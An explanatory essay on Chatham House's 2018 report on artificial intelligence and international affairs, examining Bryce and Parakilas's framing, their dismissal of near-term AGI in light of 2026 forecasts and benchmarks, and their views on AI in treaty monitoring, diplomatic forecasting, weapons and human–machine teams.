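# Hannah Bryce and Jacob Parakilas on AI and International Affairs: The Framing and Recommendations of Chatham House's 2018 Report

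## What is the 2018 report, and which parts did Bryce and Parakilas write?

*Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (2018), by M. L. Cummings, Heather Roff and colleagues, is a report of about fifty pages on how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect warfare, the safety of ordinary people and the world economy, and through them relations between states. Chatham House, a policy institute in London also known as the Royal Institute of International Affairs, published it on 14 June 2018, according to the institute's web page for the report, *Disruption Anticipated* (2018).

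Five people wrote the report. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, wrote the chapter on warfare. Heather Roff, who studied the ethics of military technology at Oxford, wrote the one on human security, and Kenneth Cukier, a senior editor at *The Economist*, wrote the one on the economy. Jacob Parakilas and Hannah Bryce, both on the Chatham House staff, wrote the introduction and the concluding chapter, which ends with six policy recommendations.

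Cummings defines AI in general terms as a computer system's ability to do things that usually take human intelligence, such as recognising speech or making decisions. She calls this definition oversimplified, since a house thermostat arguably meets it. Machine learning is a subset of AI in which programs "learn" by going through data instead of being written entirely by people. Parakilas and Bryce distinguish all of this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any cognitive task that now takes human intelligence. They judged AGI to be distant and wrote about what more limited systems could do.

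### Two signed chapters and an unsigned summary

Parakilas was deputy head of the institute's US and the Americas Programme from 2014 to 2019, according to his author page at a current-affairs magazine, The Diplomat's *Jacob Parakilas*. His job was to explain American policy to people outside America, and he had researched nuclear weapons, armed groups in the Middle East and the arms trade in Mexico. Bryce had been assistant head of the International Security Department. Earlier she had managed mine-clearance programmes in Sudan, South Sudan and Vietnam, according to a biography from a network for women in the security field, WIIS UK's *Our Advisory Committee*. Neither biography lists technical work on AI. The two came to the subject from weapons policy and humanitarian work, and they relied on the three specialists for most of the technical material.

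Bryce left the institute in January 2018, by WIIS UK's account, some five months before the report came out. Yet both of the chapters that carry her name mention the Toronto Declaration, a human rights statement of May 2018. So somebody revised the text after her departure, and the report gives no indication who. The order of the names also changes, with Parakilas first on the introduction and Bryce first on the concluding chapter. It would be unwise to hang much on that. The safest course is to credit both chapters to both authors. (Bryce went on to become a clerk in the House of Commons. Parakilas later worked on defence relations at the US embassy in London and then joined the research organisation RAND Europe, according to ICDS's *Jacob Parakilas*, a speaker's biography.)

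The executive summary, however, is unsigned, and its wording sometimes goes further than Bryce and Parakilas's. Its writer calls the AI of 2018 "somewhat mundane" and says it will very likely remain so for the foreseeable future. In their concluding chapter, Bryce and Parakilas use "mundane" only for AI already in everyday use, such as navigation and text translation. Quoting the summary as their view may therefore attribute to them a claim they did not sign.

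Chatham House is not the author either. According to a notice at the front of the report, the institute "does not express opinions of its own" and the opinions belong to the authors, so "Chatham House recommends" is at best shorthand. The institute's short popular version of the recommendations, *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs* (2018), credits the report to all five authors, although only Bryce and Parakilas signed the chapter containing the recommendations.

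### Money and time horizon

Chatham House's own Director's Research and Innovation Fund provided the basic funding. Two of the outside authors also had their own sponsors. Cummings thanks the US Army, the Air Force, the Office of Naval Research, NASA and the National Science Foundation for supporting the research behind her chapter. Roff thanks the Canadian government, the Future of Life Foundation and Google DeepMind, an AI company. Her connection to DeepMind, which she disclosed, is relevant because one of her footnotes cites the company's panel of unpaid outside reviewers for its health work as an example of oversight. Cukier was a member of the Chatham House Council.

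The report looks 10 to 15 years ahead, a range given in the unsigned summary and repeated in Roff's chapter. Counted from June 2018, that period ends between 2028 and 2033, and as of December 2026 eight and a half years of it have passed. Parakilas and Bryce are less specific, promising a "snapshot" of some of the nearer-term consequences. A forecast of theirs that has not come true by 2026 may not be due yet, unless events have already proved it wrong.

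### The first half of 2018

Foreign-policy institutes were only beginning to take up AI when the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*, by Scott, Heumann and Lorenz (2018), in January 2018. The paper grew out of a workshop held with the German Foreign Ministry in September 2017. Scott and his co-authors made what they called a pragmatic proposal, that diplomats should use the tools they already had while working towards deeper changes.

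Three relevant events took place in 2018 while Chatham House was finishing the report. In March a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, the first time an autonomously operated vehicle had killed a pedestrian. In April government experts met at the United Nations to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack. Their central question was how much control people should keep. In May a group of international non-governmental organisations opened the Toronto Declaration for signature, asking governments and companies to respect equality and non-discrimination when they build machine-learning systems. Parakilas and Bryce called such steps "welcome, but nascent".

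Bryce and Parakilas also thought that public discussion of AI ran to extremes and left little room for sober analysis of the next few years. They saw as typical an August 2017 warning by Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea. Much of the report's framing is a reaction to such claims.

### Cummings on warfare

Chatham House first published Cummings's chapter as a separate paper in January 2017. She sorts human and machine reasoning into four levels by how much uncertainty each involves. The lowest level is skills, such as keeping an aircraft steady by its instruments, and the next is rules, such as the procedure for an engine fire. The third is knowledge, which is needed when no rule fits, as when an airline captain chose in 2009 to ditch in the Hudson River after losing both engines. The highest is expertise, or fast judgement when almost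 everything is unclear. Computers are good at skills but bad at expertise, which is what a decision to fire on a particular person requires. She argues that an autonomous drone might hit a fixed target on a military base but could not tell from live images that it had found the right person and would kill nobody else. To show how weak machine vision was at the time, she cites an algorithm that named objects correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing from some 22,000 categories.

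Cummings's other argument, that AI expertise was moving from defence firms to commercial ones, mattered more to Bryce and Parakilas. Worldwide, aerospace and defence companies spent about 15 per cent as much on research and development as the information and communication sector, and a third as much as the car industry. Engineers moved to the firms that spent more. In 2015, for example, Uber hired 40 roboticists from one centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Cummings feared that armed forces would end up leasing AI from Google, Amazon or Facebook, and that defence firms short of talent would field systems with poor safeguards. She therefore thought the safety of even semi-autonomous weapons was a more immediate issue than a ban. The spending figures cover whole industries and do not separate out work on autonomy, so they are good evidence that commercial firms could outbid defence firms for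 engineers, but only indirect evidence of how advanced each was in AI.

### Roff on human security

Human security means the safety and welfare of people, not of states. The idea became widely used after a 1994 United Nations report, which divided it into seven parts, ranging from food and health to political freedom. Critics say it is so broad that it excludes nothing. Roff, whose chapter first appeared in May 2017, agrees that the breadth is a difficulty, but she says the practical problem is that the people who ought to respond to a crisis often do not see it coming, cannot plan for it in time or lack the means to act. She thinks AI can help with all three. For early warning, she points to EMBERS, a system that forecasts major social events from tweets, news, satellite images and restaurant bookings. She reports 94 per cent accuracy up to eight days ahead, a figure from a project web page.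 She gives no rate of false alarms, which an aid agency would need just as much when deciding whether to move supplies.

She notes that the United Nations takes six to 12 months to plan and field a credible peacekeeping mission, and she proposes using algorithms to work out routes, stocks and schedules. These could speed up logistics, but she attributes much of the delay to politics and tight budgets, which scheduling software would not fix.

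Roff is most cautious about the claim that AI gives people more power over their lives, because it can also take power away. She cites software that US courts consulted in sentencing, which wrongly scored black defendants as more likely to reoffend. She also cites the fingerprinting of refugees, whose data could be used for political repression if the wrong people obtained it. She proposes judging each application by what it does for the least advantaged, a test she borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, and making the technology open source. But she concedes in a footnote that governments and corporations hold most of the data that powerful AI needs. Open-source code alone therefore does not give a poor country fair access.

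### Cukier on the economy

Cukier expects AI to create a great deal of wealth and to spread it unevenly. The forecasts he collects vary widely, both on the economic gain and on jobs. One study, which Facebook paid for, put the gain at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, while Bank of America Merrill Lynch expected robotics and AI together to have an annual impact of $14 trillion to $33 trillion. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford found 47 per cent of US jobs susceptible to automation, but a study for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put the share of automatable jobs at 9 per cent. Much of that gap arises because Frey and Osborne looked at whole occupations and the OECD study looked at the tasks within them. Cukier leans towards the lower figure. He notes that machines took over about 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth during the 19th century,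 yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheap and people bought far more of it. He worries more about wages, which can lag for decades. British workers saw no substantial real gains until some 60 years after the industrial revolution began.

Cukier argues that poor countries have usually grown by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and that this route closes if robots do the work in rich countries instead. Yet he also sees "a good chance" that AI will leave the economic balance between nations much as it was. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese venture capitalist, had predicted that every other country would become an economic dependent of the United States or China, which Cukier finds too cynical. His own view depends on countries adopting AI at roughly the same pace, and he supports it by pointing to the quick spread of mobile phones. That comparison shows that poor countries can take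 up a new product fast, but it shows much less about who collects the profits, and Cukier himself writes that whoever owns the robots owns the means of production.

### What the report leaves out

Parakilas and Bryce say the report does not cover medicine, public health or law, which they think AI might transform within a decade or two. Roff does discuss diagnosing disease by mobile phone, however, and Cukier discusses the work of lawyers. Parakilas and Bryce also leave out how AI might interfere with democratic processes, which they thought deserved its own study. According to the summary, public attention had turned to AI-assisted disinformation only towards the end of the work, and the institute's writers intended "to focus on this area in follow-up work".

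Two papers from the International Security Department fit that promise, both by Sophia Ignatidou, a former journalist who joined Chatham House in 2018. The European Union's delegation in Washington commissioned the first, *EU–US Cooperation on Tackling Disinformation* (3 October 2019), in which AI is a minor theme. Ignatidou attributes disinformation mainly to how digital companies handle data and distribute content, and she advises governments to regulate distribution rather than subject matter. *AI-driven Personalization in Digital Media* (2 December 2019) is the closer match. In it, Ignatidou argues that news organisations and social media were adopting machine learning to decide what each person sees, with almost no oversight, and that this put political debate and elections at risk.

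Neither paper carries Parakilas's or Bryce's name, and Ignatidou does not present either one in its summary or introduction as a sequel to the 2018 report. The link is an inference from the department, the timing and the subject. She did cover a development that came too late for the 2018 report, noting in a footnote to the October paper that OpenAI had at first withheld its text generator GPT-2 for fear of making disinformation worse.

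## Why did they set human-level AI aside, and has that held up?

On the first page of their introduction to the report by Cummings and colleagues, Parakilas and Bryce explain why they leave out AGI. Citing the sociologist Max Weber, they define politics as weighing competing objectives against each other. They write that it is as complicated as the people who do it, and more so between states, so it may be one of the hardest human activities to automate. This implies that only AGI could take it over, and they think AGI will take "decades, or perhaps centuries" to develop.

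Even if the technology moves much faster than that, they expect people to resist giving responsibility to machines, as people already were in the arguments over driverless cars and robotic weapons. They therefore find it hard to imagine political decisions passing to machines "in their entirety". In their view, presidents and foreign ministers will still be human, but AI will change the information that reaches them, the staff structures that supply it and how quickly they have to decide.

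Parakilas and Bryce give no footnote for their timing estimate, and they cite no survey of researchers or trend in computing power. The closest they come to evidence is comparing a child, who can recognise a cat from any angle, with a computer that has sorted thousands of cat pictures but may fail when the cat's face is out of view. For this they cite a machine-learning paper from 2012, which was six years old when the report came out. The unsigned executive summary adds that AGI would require advances in hardware, in software and in our understanding of what cognition is. Needing these advances is a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't help in choosing between 20 years and 200. The argument also depends on the assumption that engineers must understand thinking before they can build a machine that thinks.

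The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about resistance, which Parakilas and Bryce meant to hold even if they were wrong about the timing. If AI matched people within a few years, politics would presumably stop being hard to automate too, and only human reluctance would keep machines out of office.

### What "disruption" means here

Parakilas and Bryce expect AI to have large effects through many indirect changes. This is why they can call the effects "diffuse, and subtle" in a report titled *Disruption Anticipated*, and also write that AI might be one of the defining trends of the coming decades. Replacing truck drivers and ship crews with machines, for example, would hardly alter the day-to-day running of the international system, but the loss of jobs could cause widespread economic and political disruption. Autonomous weapons might make armed forces only marginally stronger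 in the near term, but still fundamentally change how policymakers see and respond to threats.

This is a reasonable way to think about a technology that spreads through offices and supply chains, but it is hard to test. Parakilas and Bryce do not say how large the combined effect would be, or by when, so a calm decade and a turbulent one would both fit their account. They also use "disruption" in more than one sense. In the concluding chapter they ask the public to move beyond an "apocalyptic vision of robotic disruption", though someone who had seen only the report's title might expect it to present roughly that vision.

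### The complaint about extreme scenarios

Bryce and Parakilas had a second reason for leaving AGI out, which does not depend on when AGI might arrive. They thought talk like Musk's North Korea comparison often "crowds out sober analysis". They do not deny that AI is dangerous. They want near-term work to demystify the technology and get its developers talking to its regulators, without losing sight of how AI may alter the structure of power. They have a similar worry about "killer robots". They write that moving towards a ban could be useful, but that a dominant focus on lethal machines may obscure the much broader range of non-lethal uses.

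Bryce and Parakilas's only evidence that extreme talk about AI crowds out near-term questions is a remark by a businessman, Elon Musk. They would need some sign that such talk led officials or researchers to neglect those questions. Musk's own conduct is evidence against the claim, because he was also pressing for the kind of international discussion they wanted. Nine days after CNBC reported the North Korea comparison, the *Guardian* reported that he had joined an open letter urging the United Nations to protect people from lethal autonomous weapons, a letter that Bryce and Parakilas cite in the same chapter.

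The unsigned summary is more conciliatory. It says that better management of AI in the near term "might also reinforce" efforts against longer-term risks. Chatham House's web page for the report is firmer, saying that near-term management must improve in order to reduce those risks. Neither text explains how. One plausible route is through institutions, since a regulator with trained staff and a right to inspect ordinary systems would be better prepared when stronger ones arrived. The rules themselves might be less useful for AGI, because most rules for ordinary software assume that its operators control it, and the worst fears about AGI are about losing that control.

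### The timing claim in late 2026

By December 2026 "centuries" looks badly wrong, and "decades" looks doubtful. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

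METR also set models some tasks that, like politics, depend on judgement rather than on answers that can be checked. The results were poorer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, and this is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This gives some support to the claim that politics is hard to automate, but it suggests only that progress there lags. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

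The writer Ramez Naam makes a sharper objection to the benchmarks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam found that extrapolations of METR's measure gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. At METR's rate of doubling, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam's more damaging point is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, AGI could be a good deal further off than the benchmarks suggest, though it would take a very long slowdown to return to an estimate of centuries.

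Forecasts of AGI have moved closer. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, or by about 2028 or 2029. He uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to what Parakilas and Bryce meant by it.

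His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports that he gives even odds of reaching it by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. In November 2026, the news site Digg reported that he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional figure. The two men's forecasts are hardly independent, since they co-founded the same company and it has an interest in the answer. RAND (2025), a study from outside the industry, gives 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, as a plausible window for AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work.

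Track record partly determines how far to trust such dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which is a large assumption, the AGI Hassabis predicts would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Professional-grade forecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected progress to be slower than it was, as had Parakilas and Bryce.

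These dates matter because the report's outlook extends only to somewhere between 2028 and 2033. Hassabis's forecast falls within that range, while Legg's forecast for minimal AGI falls at the start of it and his forecast for full AGI around the end. Yet none of the six recommendations concerns AGI. If RAND's window is right and AGI comes late in it, "decades" will be only just correct. In 2018, thinking AGI unlikely within 15 years was quite defensible. Leaving it out of the planning altogether is harder to defend, because Bryce and Parakilas gave no estimate of how unlikely it was and the consequences would be so large.

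### Would people hand over the decisions?

People could refuse to be governed by AGI even if it arrived early, so resistance has to be judged separately from timing. A dispute in November 2026 offers some evidence. Axios, a news site, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly supported keeping humans in charge. According to *Newsweek*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

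On the whole this favours Parakilas and Bryce. None of the three executives wanted to be seen arguing for rule by machine, which suggests that they expected the public to dislike it. But the resistance is evidently weaker among some of the people building the systems, and what people resist has changed. Parakilas and Bryce used driverless cars as an example of people's reluctance to give up responsibility, whereas Amodei, defending himself eight years later, used driving a car as an example of a mere task, as distinct from governing society.

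Albania has come nearest to the robotic minister that Parakilas and Bryce thought so remote. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee public procurement. But the president's decree made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

That is what the resistance premise would predict. But Parakilas and Bryce's argument doesn't separate being responsible for a decision from making it. A minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends is still responsible, but has more or less stopped deciding. Parakilas and Bryce list the speed of critical decisions among the things AI may change, and a faster pace leaves leaders less time to check an AI system's output. They also write that AI must prove at least as effective as people, at a similar cost, before officials adopt it. If a system met that condition,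 officials would lose one of their better reasons for refusing it.

The concluding chapter is less firm on this point than the introduction, where AI informs decision-makers but does not take decisions. Bryce and Parakilas now expect humans and machines to become more integrated in "both operational and decision-making roles", and they discuss harm from decisions made "by (or with) algorithms". The passages agree if AI decides small matters and people decide large ones, but they never say where the line between the two should fall.

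### Parakilas's later work

After leaving Chatham House, Parakilas wrote a column on defence technology and the future of warfare, according to his ICDS biography. He returned to AI at RAND Europe, where he and ten others wrote *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024). Bryce was not among them. The UK's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office commissioned the study in March 2024. The team had four weeks to do it and drew on about 200 publications and more than 50 interviews, including one with Heather Roff.

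Parts of Black and colleagues' work resemble the 2018 report. They complain that the defence debate focuses on two extremes, killer robots and threats to human survival, and that this distracts from more mundane matters such as logistics and personnel management. They describe AGI as a long-term goal of many research programmes, but "largely theoretical at this point".

Black and colleagues handle that uncertainty differently, however. They call deep uncertainty about AI's effects one of their most important findings, and they decline to predict how the technology will most likely develop because such predictions will probably be wrong. Analysts who are confident about both the probability of an event and the damage it would do can multiply the two and plan for a few scenarios. Without that confidence, it makes more sense to look for the measures they would regret least across a wide range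 of futures. The team thought this second method was the more promising start for AI, and put no probabilities on individual risks. They therefore included AGI among their ten priority issues, arguing that some possible catastrophes are so serious, and an international response so slow to build, that work has to begin early.

They also call the choice between near-term harms and existential risk a "false dichotomy", since large governments and technology companies have the resources to address both. This comes close to rebutting the 2018 complaint about crowding out. But Parakilas was one of eleven authors, so the study cannot show that he had changed his own mind.

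In the 2018 introduction, Parakilas and Bryce contrasted limited systems with AGI and left little in between. Black and colleagues also include "broad AI", a middle category for systems that can transfer knowledge and skills across many tasks without performing at a human level. With that category, a planner in 2018 could have prepared for general-purpose systems without taking a view on when AGI would arrive.

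## What roles did they expect AI to play in international politics?

In their introduction to the report by Cummings and colleagues, Parakilas and Bryce sort the nearer-term uses of AI into three roles it would play for governments. In an analytical role, AI searches current data for what officials ought to see. In a predictive role, it forecasts events or other parties' behaviour. In an operational role, it acts in the world, as a driverless lorry or an autonomous weapon does. According to the unsigned summary, analytical uses had already begun but would probably not transform much, predictive uses would matter more but take longer, and operational uses were "unlikely to fully materialize in the near term".

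### Watching for treaty violations

Parakilas and Bryce's main example of an analytical role for AI comes from arms control. Treaties on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons may rely on sensors, and someone has to review the data. This work requires specialist training but is tedious, and a machine-learning system would not get bored. They concede that such a system might raise many false alarms, especially while learning, but expect that its accuracy "would quickly increase" with specialists overseeing and correcting it.

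A hypothetical example, not taken from the report, shows how demanding this task is. Suppose the sensors produce 1,000,000 readings in a year, ten of which record real violations. If the system detects 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless readings, it will probably catch all ten violations but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. The system would still save a lot of time. At ten minutes a reading, one specialist could check all the alarms in about a year, whereas checking every reading would take about a hundred years.

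Correcting the system is harder. By the end of the year the specialists will have marked some 10,000 false alarms and ten real ones. The system can learn a lot about harmless readings from the false alarms, so their number should fall quickly, as Parakilas and Bryce predicted. But it can learn very little about violations from ten examples, particularly if the next government to cheat uses a different method. The specialists also won't find out about violations the system missed, because they see only the alarms. Inspectors could stage violations for training, but only of kinds somebody had already thought of. The job also remains dull, since an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

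Even so, treaty monitoring may be one of the safer places to use AI. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a set of policy briefs that the political scientist Toni Erskine prepared for Australia's defence department, Benjamin Zala of Monash University recommends giving this use priority. He would also limit what governments do with AI-assisted warnings of a nuclear attack. This is sensible because a false alarm about incoming missiles could start a war, while one about a treaty would waste ten minutes of an analyst's time.

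Parakilas and Bryce also imagined AI that monitors trade and feeds into economic policy. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. Four AI agents searched the web and estimated 16 US economic indicators every hour before the official figures came out. Over six months the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, tied with the median estimate of the professional economists whom Bloomberg surveys. The score gave most weight to the figures that move share prices, and accuracy varied widely between indicators. Zhao and colleagues checked in three ways whether the agents were copying the professionals and found no sign of it. By the time they published, GPT-5 was no longer among the strongest models.

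### Forecasting a negotiation

Parakilas and Bryce illustrate prediction with a negotiation over trade or security in which each side uses machine learning to forecast the others' positions and tactics. They saw that this is harder than most forecasting because a negotiator, unlike a storm, might change course in response to a prediction. One government's software might predict that another will give way on tariffs in the final week. If the second government suspects this, perhaps because its own software predicts the pressure, it can hold out. The unsigned summary adds that if such systems became accurate and trusted, they could open a power gap between the governments that have them and those that do not.

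In 2018 Parakilas and Bryce wrote that predictive algorithms were "not yet necessarily more accurate than their human equivalents". They cited a 2015 paper on automating data science, a field quite different from diplomacy, but their caution was fair. It is now out of date for standard forecasting questions, on which the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. But individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a foreign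 ministry would need to know which bots to trust.

ForecastBench, a rival test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute considers these questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

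One good objection, made in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate them. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same caveat itself. The other good objection is that entrants are given the current market price on market questions. In August, Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten that price. Entrants can therefore score well by staying close to it, but a negotiator has no such price to follow. The disagreement supports another of Parakilas and Bryce's expectations, that prediction was unlikely to have "one clear standard of success".

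Negotiators also need conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another. Most of what a diplomat wants to know has this form, such as whether the other side will sign if their own government drops the inspection clause. The writer Scott Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats top people on traditional forecasts, but his *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because the government either drops the clause or keeps it, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

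### Data or method?

Parakilas and Bryce set aside election and economic forecasting because they think it depends more on the amount of data available than on machine learning. They give no evidence for this, and later work supports it only in part. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) tested forecasts of five economic variables over almost 40 years, changing one feature of the method at a time. More data helped, most of all with forecasts further ahead, but they called nonlinearity the "true game changer". A nonlinear method can allow for, say, a rise in interest rates having little effect up to some point and a large effect beyond it. Such methods gained more when they also had plenty of data, which suggests that data and machine learning complement each other.

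*LGB+* (2026) compared statistical and machine-learning methods with a long-running survey of professional forecasters. It concluded that the professionals' judgement and fresh information give them an edge when a policy shift changes how the economy behaves, a situation that matters a good deal to governments.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer mixed evidence. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that, on the eve of the vote, forecasts of the chance of a Democratic Senate ranged from 50 per cent at *The Economist* to 82 per cent at Silver Bulletin. The forecasters had much the same public polls, so most of that spread presumably came from their methods. The Democrats won, but a single result cannot show that 82 per cent was a better forecast than 50.

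In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, an informal test in a partisan newsletter, Wheeler (2026) found that ten chatbots all predicted a Democratic Senate when they could read polls and betting markets, but six switched to the Republicans when they couldn't. This is thin evidence that access to this data matters. However, in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots that used the same AI model with different search tools scored about the same, so changing the search tool may not help much once a bot can find the news.

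### Weapons and cyberattacks

Parakilas and Bryce were more sceptical about operational AI. They argued that an autonomous strike aircraft has more endurance than a piloted one and is easier to risk, but is less flexible, so it is not inherently more powerful. They allowed that faster-than-human reactions might eventually matter in space, in cyberspace or with hypersonic weapons. They also thought swarms of small robots might create new kinds of military capability, but that it was too early to call the technology ready. Their argument about strike aircraft compares a single autonomous aircraft with a single piloted one, but an air force with expendable aircraft can also send many of them, as they partly concede in their remark about swarms.

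Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, single out the AI systems that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets, which are among the most notorious military AI of recent years. Under Parakilas and Bryce's scheme, this use of AI counts as analysis because the software sorts data for a person who decides, even though an air strike follows. The scheme separates informing from acting more sharply than armies do. Gaza is also a poor test of Parakilas and Bryce's claim about the balance of power, because Israel was already much the stronger side.

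They named cyberweapons as a possible exception, writing that autonomy and machine learning might make them "far more effective and adaptable". This looks like the best judgment in their discussion of weapons. By December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had found that leading models could break into simulated company networks without human help.

A state would find it harder to attack an alert opponent. These models are also general-purpose commercial products, whereas Parakilas and Bryce had purpose-built weapons in mind. A model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner close it. The effect on the balance of power will depend largely on who gets such models first and how fast defenders fix the weaknesses they find.

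### Centaurs

In all three roles, Parakilas and Bryce expected AI to arrive gradually and to work alongside people. They did not expect "artificial analysts" to be ready to take over. They favoured teams of people and machines, known as centaurs, which the US had already tried for military use. In these teams, the machine processes the data, and the person spot-checks and corrects its work and works out how to respond.

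Their case for this starts from a crash in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S in self-driving mode drove at full speed into the side of a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Sunlight was reflecting off the white trailer, and the car's sensors could not distinguish it from the sky, so the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Parakilas and Bryce find it hard to imagine a person making that mistake, but people make other mistakes that AI systems don't, such as driving drunk. If people and machines make different mistakes, each can catch what the other misses. As a hypothetical example, if each overlooked one danger in 100 and their lapses were unrelated, both would overlook the same danger only once in 10,000.

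But the Tesla already had a human supervisor, and investigators held the driver ultimately responsible for failing to oversee the system properly. Although the crash is good evidence that people and machines make different mistakes, it does little to show that pairing them will catch those mistakes. Once a driver relies on the car to watch the road, the driver's lapses are no longer independent of the car's, and the risk rises from one in 10,000 back towards one in 100. Parakilas and Bryce did see this danger in general terms, warning that without very careful design and testing of the human–machine interface, "responsibility can slip through the cracks".

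Spot-checks also have limits. In the treaty example, a specialist who checked 1,000 readings at random would have about a 1 in 100 chance of finding any violation.

There is better evidence for combining human and machine judgement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus of busy prediction markets. Yet combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so the AI contributed something the traders had missed. However, a formula combined the forecasts, so there was no human supervisor who could grow complacent.

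Parakilas and Bryce's test for adopting AI is whether it produces equal or better results at a similar cost. AI probably passes on ordinary forecasting questions, since, as Alexander notes, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. It would struggle to pass quickly in treaty monitoring, because ten violations a year are too few to show whether the system or the analysts do better. The test may be too lenient for decisions to use force. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in one of the briefs Erskine collected that states should not replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate. She reasons that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

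### Accountability and the black box

In the concluding chapter, Bryce and Parakilas also give centaurs a political purpose. They call accountability a key tenet of liberal democracy, and a centaur in principle leaves ultimate responsibility with a person. They think this matters even more because of the black box problem, the difficulty of explaining how an AI system reached its output. When a minister acts on an algorithm's advice, voters still have someone to question, and they can vote the government out.

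This guarantees that there is somebody to blame for a decision but not that anyone can explain it, because the minister may have no idea why the system advised what it did. Erskine and Miller stress this problem for decisions to go to war, which other states and a country's own citizens expect its government to justify. A government that relied on a black box might be unable to defend its decision or even fully understand it.

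Their article introduces a collection of 13 others. Two of these suggest remedies, both of which assume that keeping a person in charge is not enough. Sarah Logan observes that democracies hold leaders to account for unjust wars partly through paperwork, such as records of meetings, and that AI might displace this paperwork. She would borrow rules of evidence from international criminal law so that investigators could apportion blame without complete records. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body that would help designate in advance who must answer for decisions that AI has shaped.

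### AI advice on going to war

The more serious difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question. Erskine and Miller take nuclear weapons as the extreme case. Governments broadly agree that people must make the decision to use them, a position Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in November 2024. Erskine and Miller think this is not enough, because a leader who depends on AI for intelligence and advice could end up "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs". The United States also has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each could bring its own AI's assessment to the president. Parakilas and Bryce pictured an analyst working with a machine, but the advice reaching a president would have passed through many such pairs.

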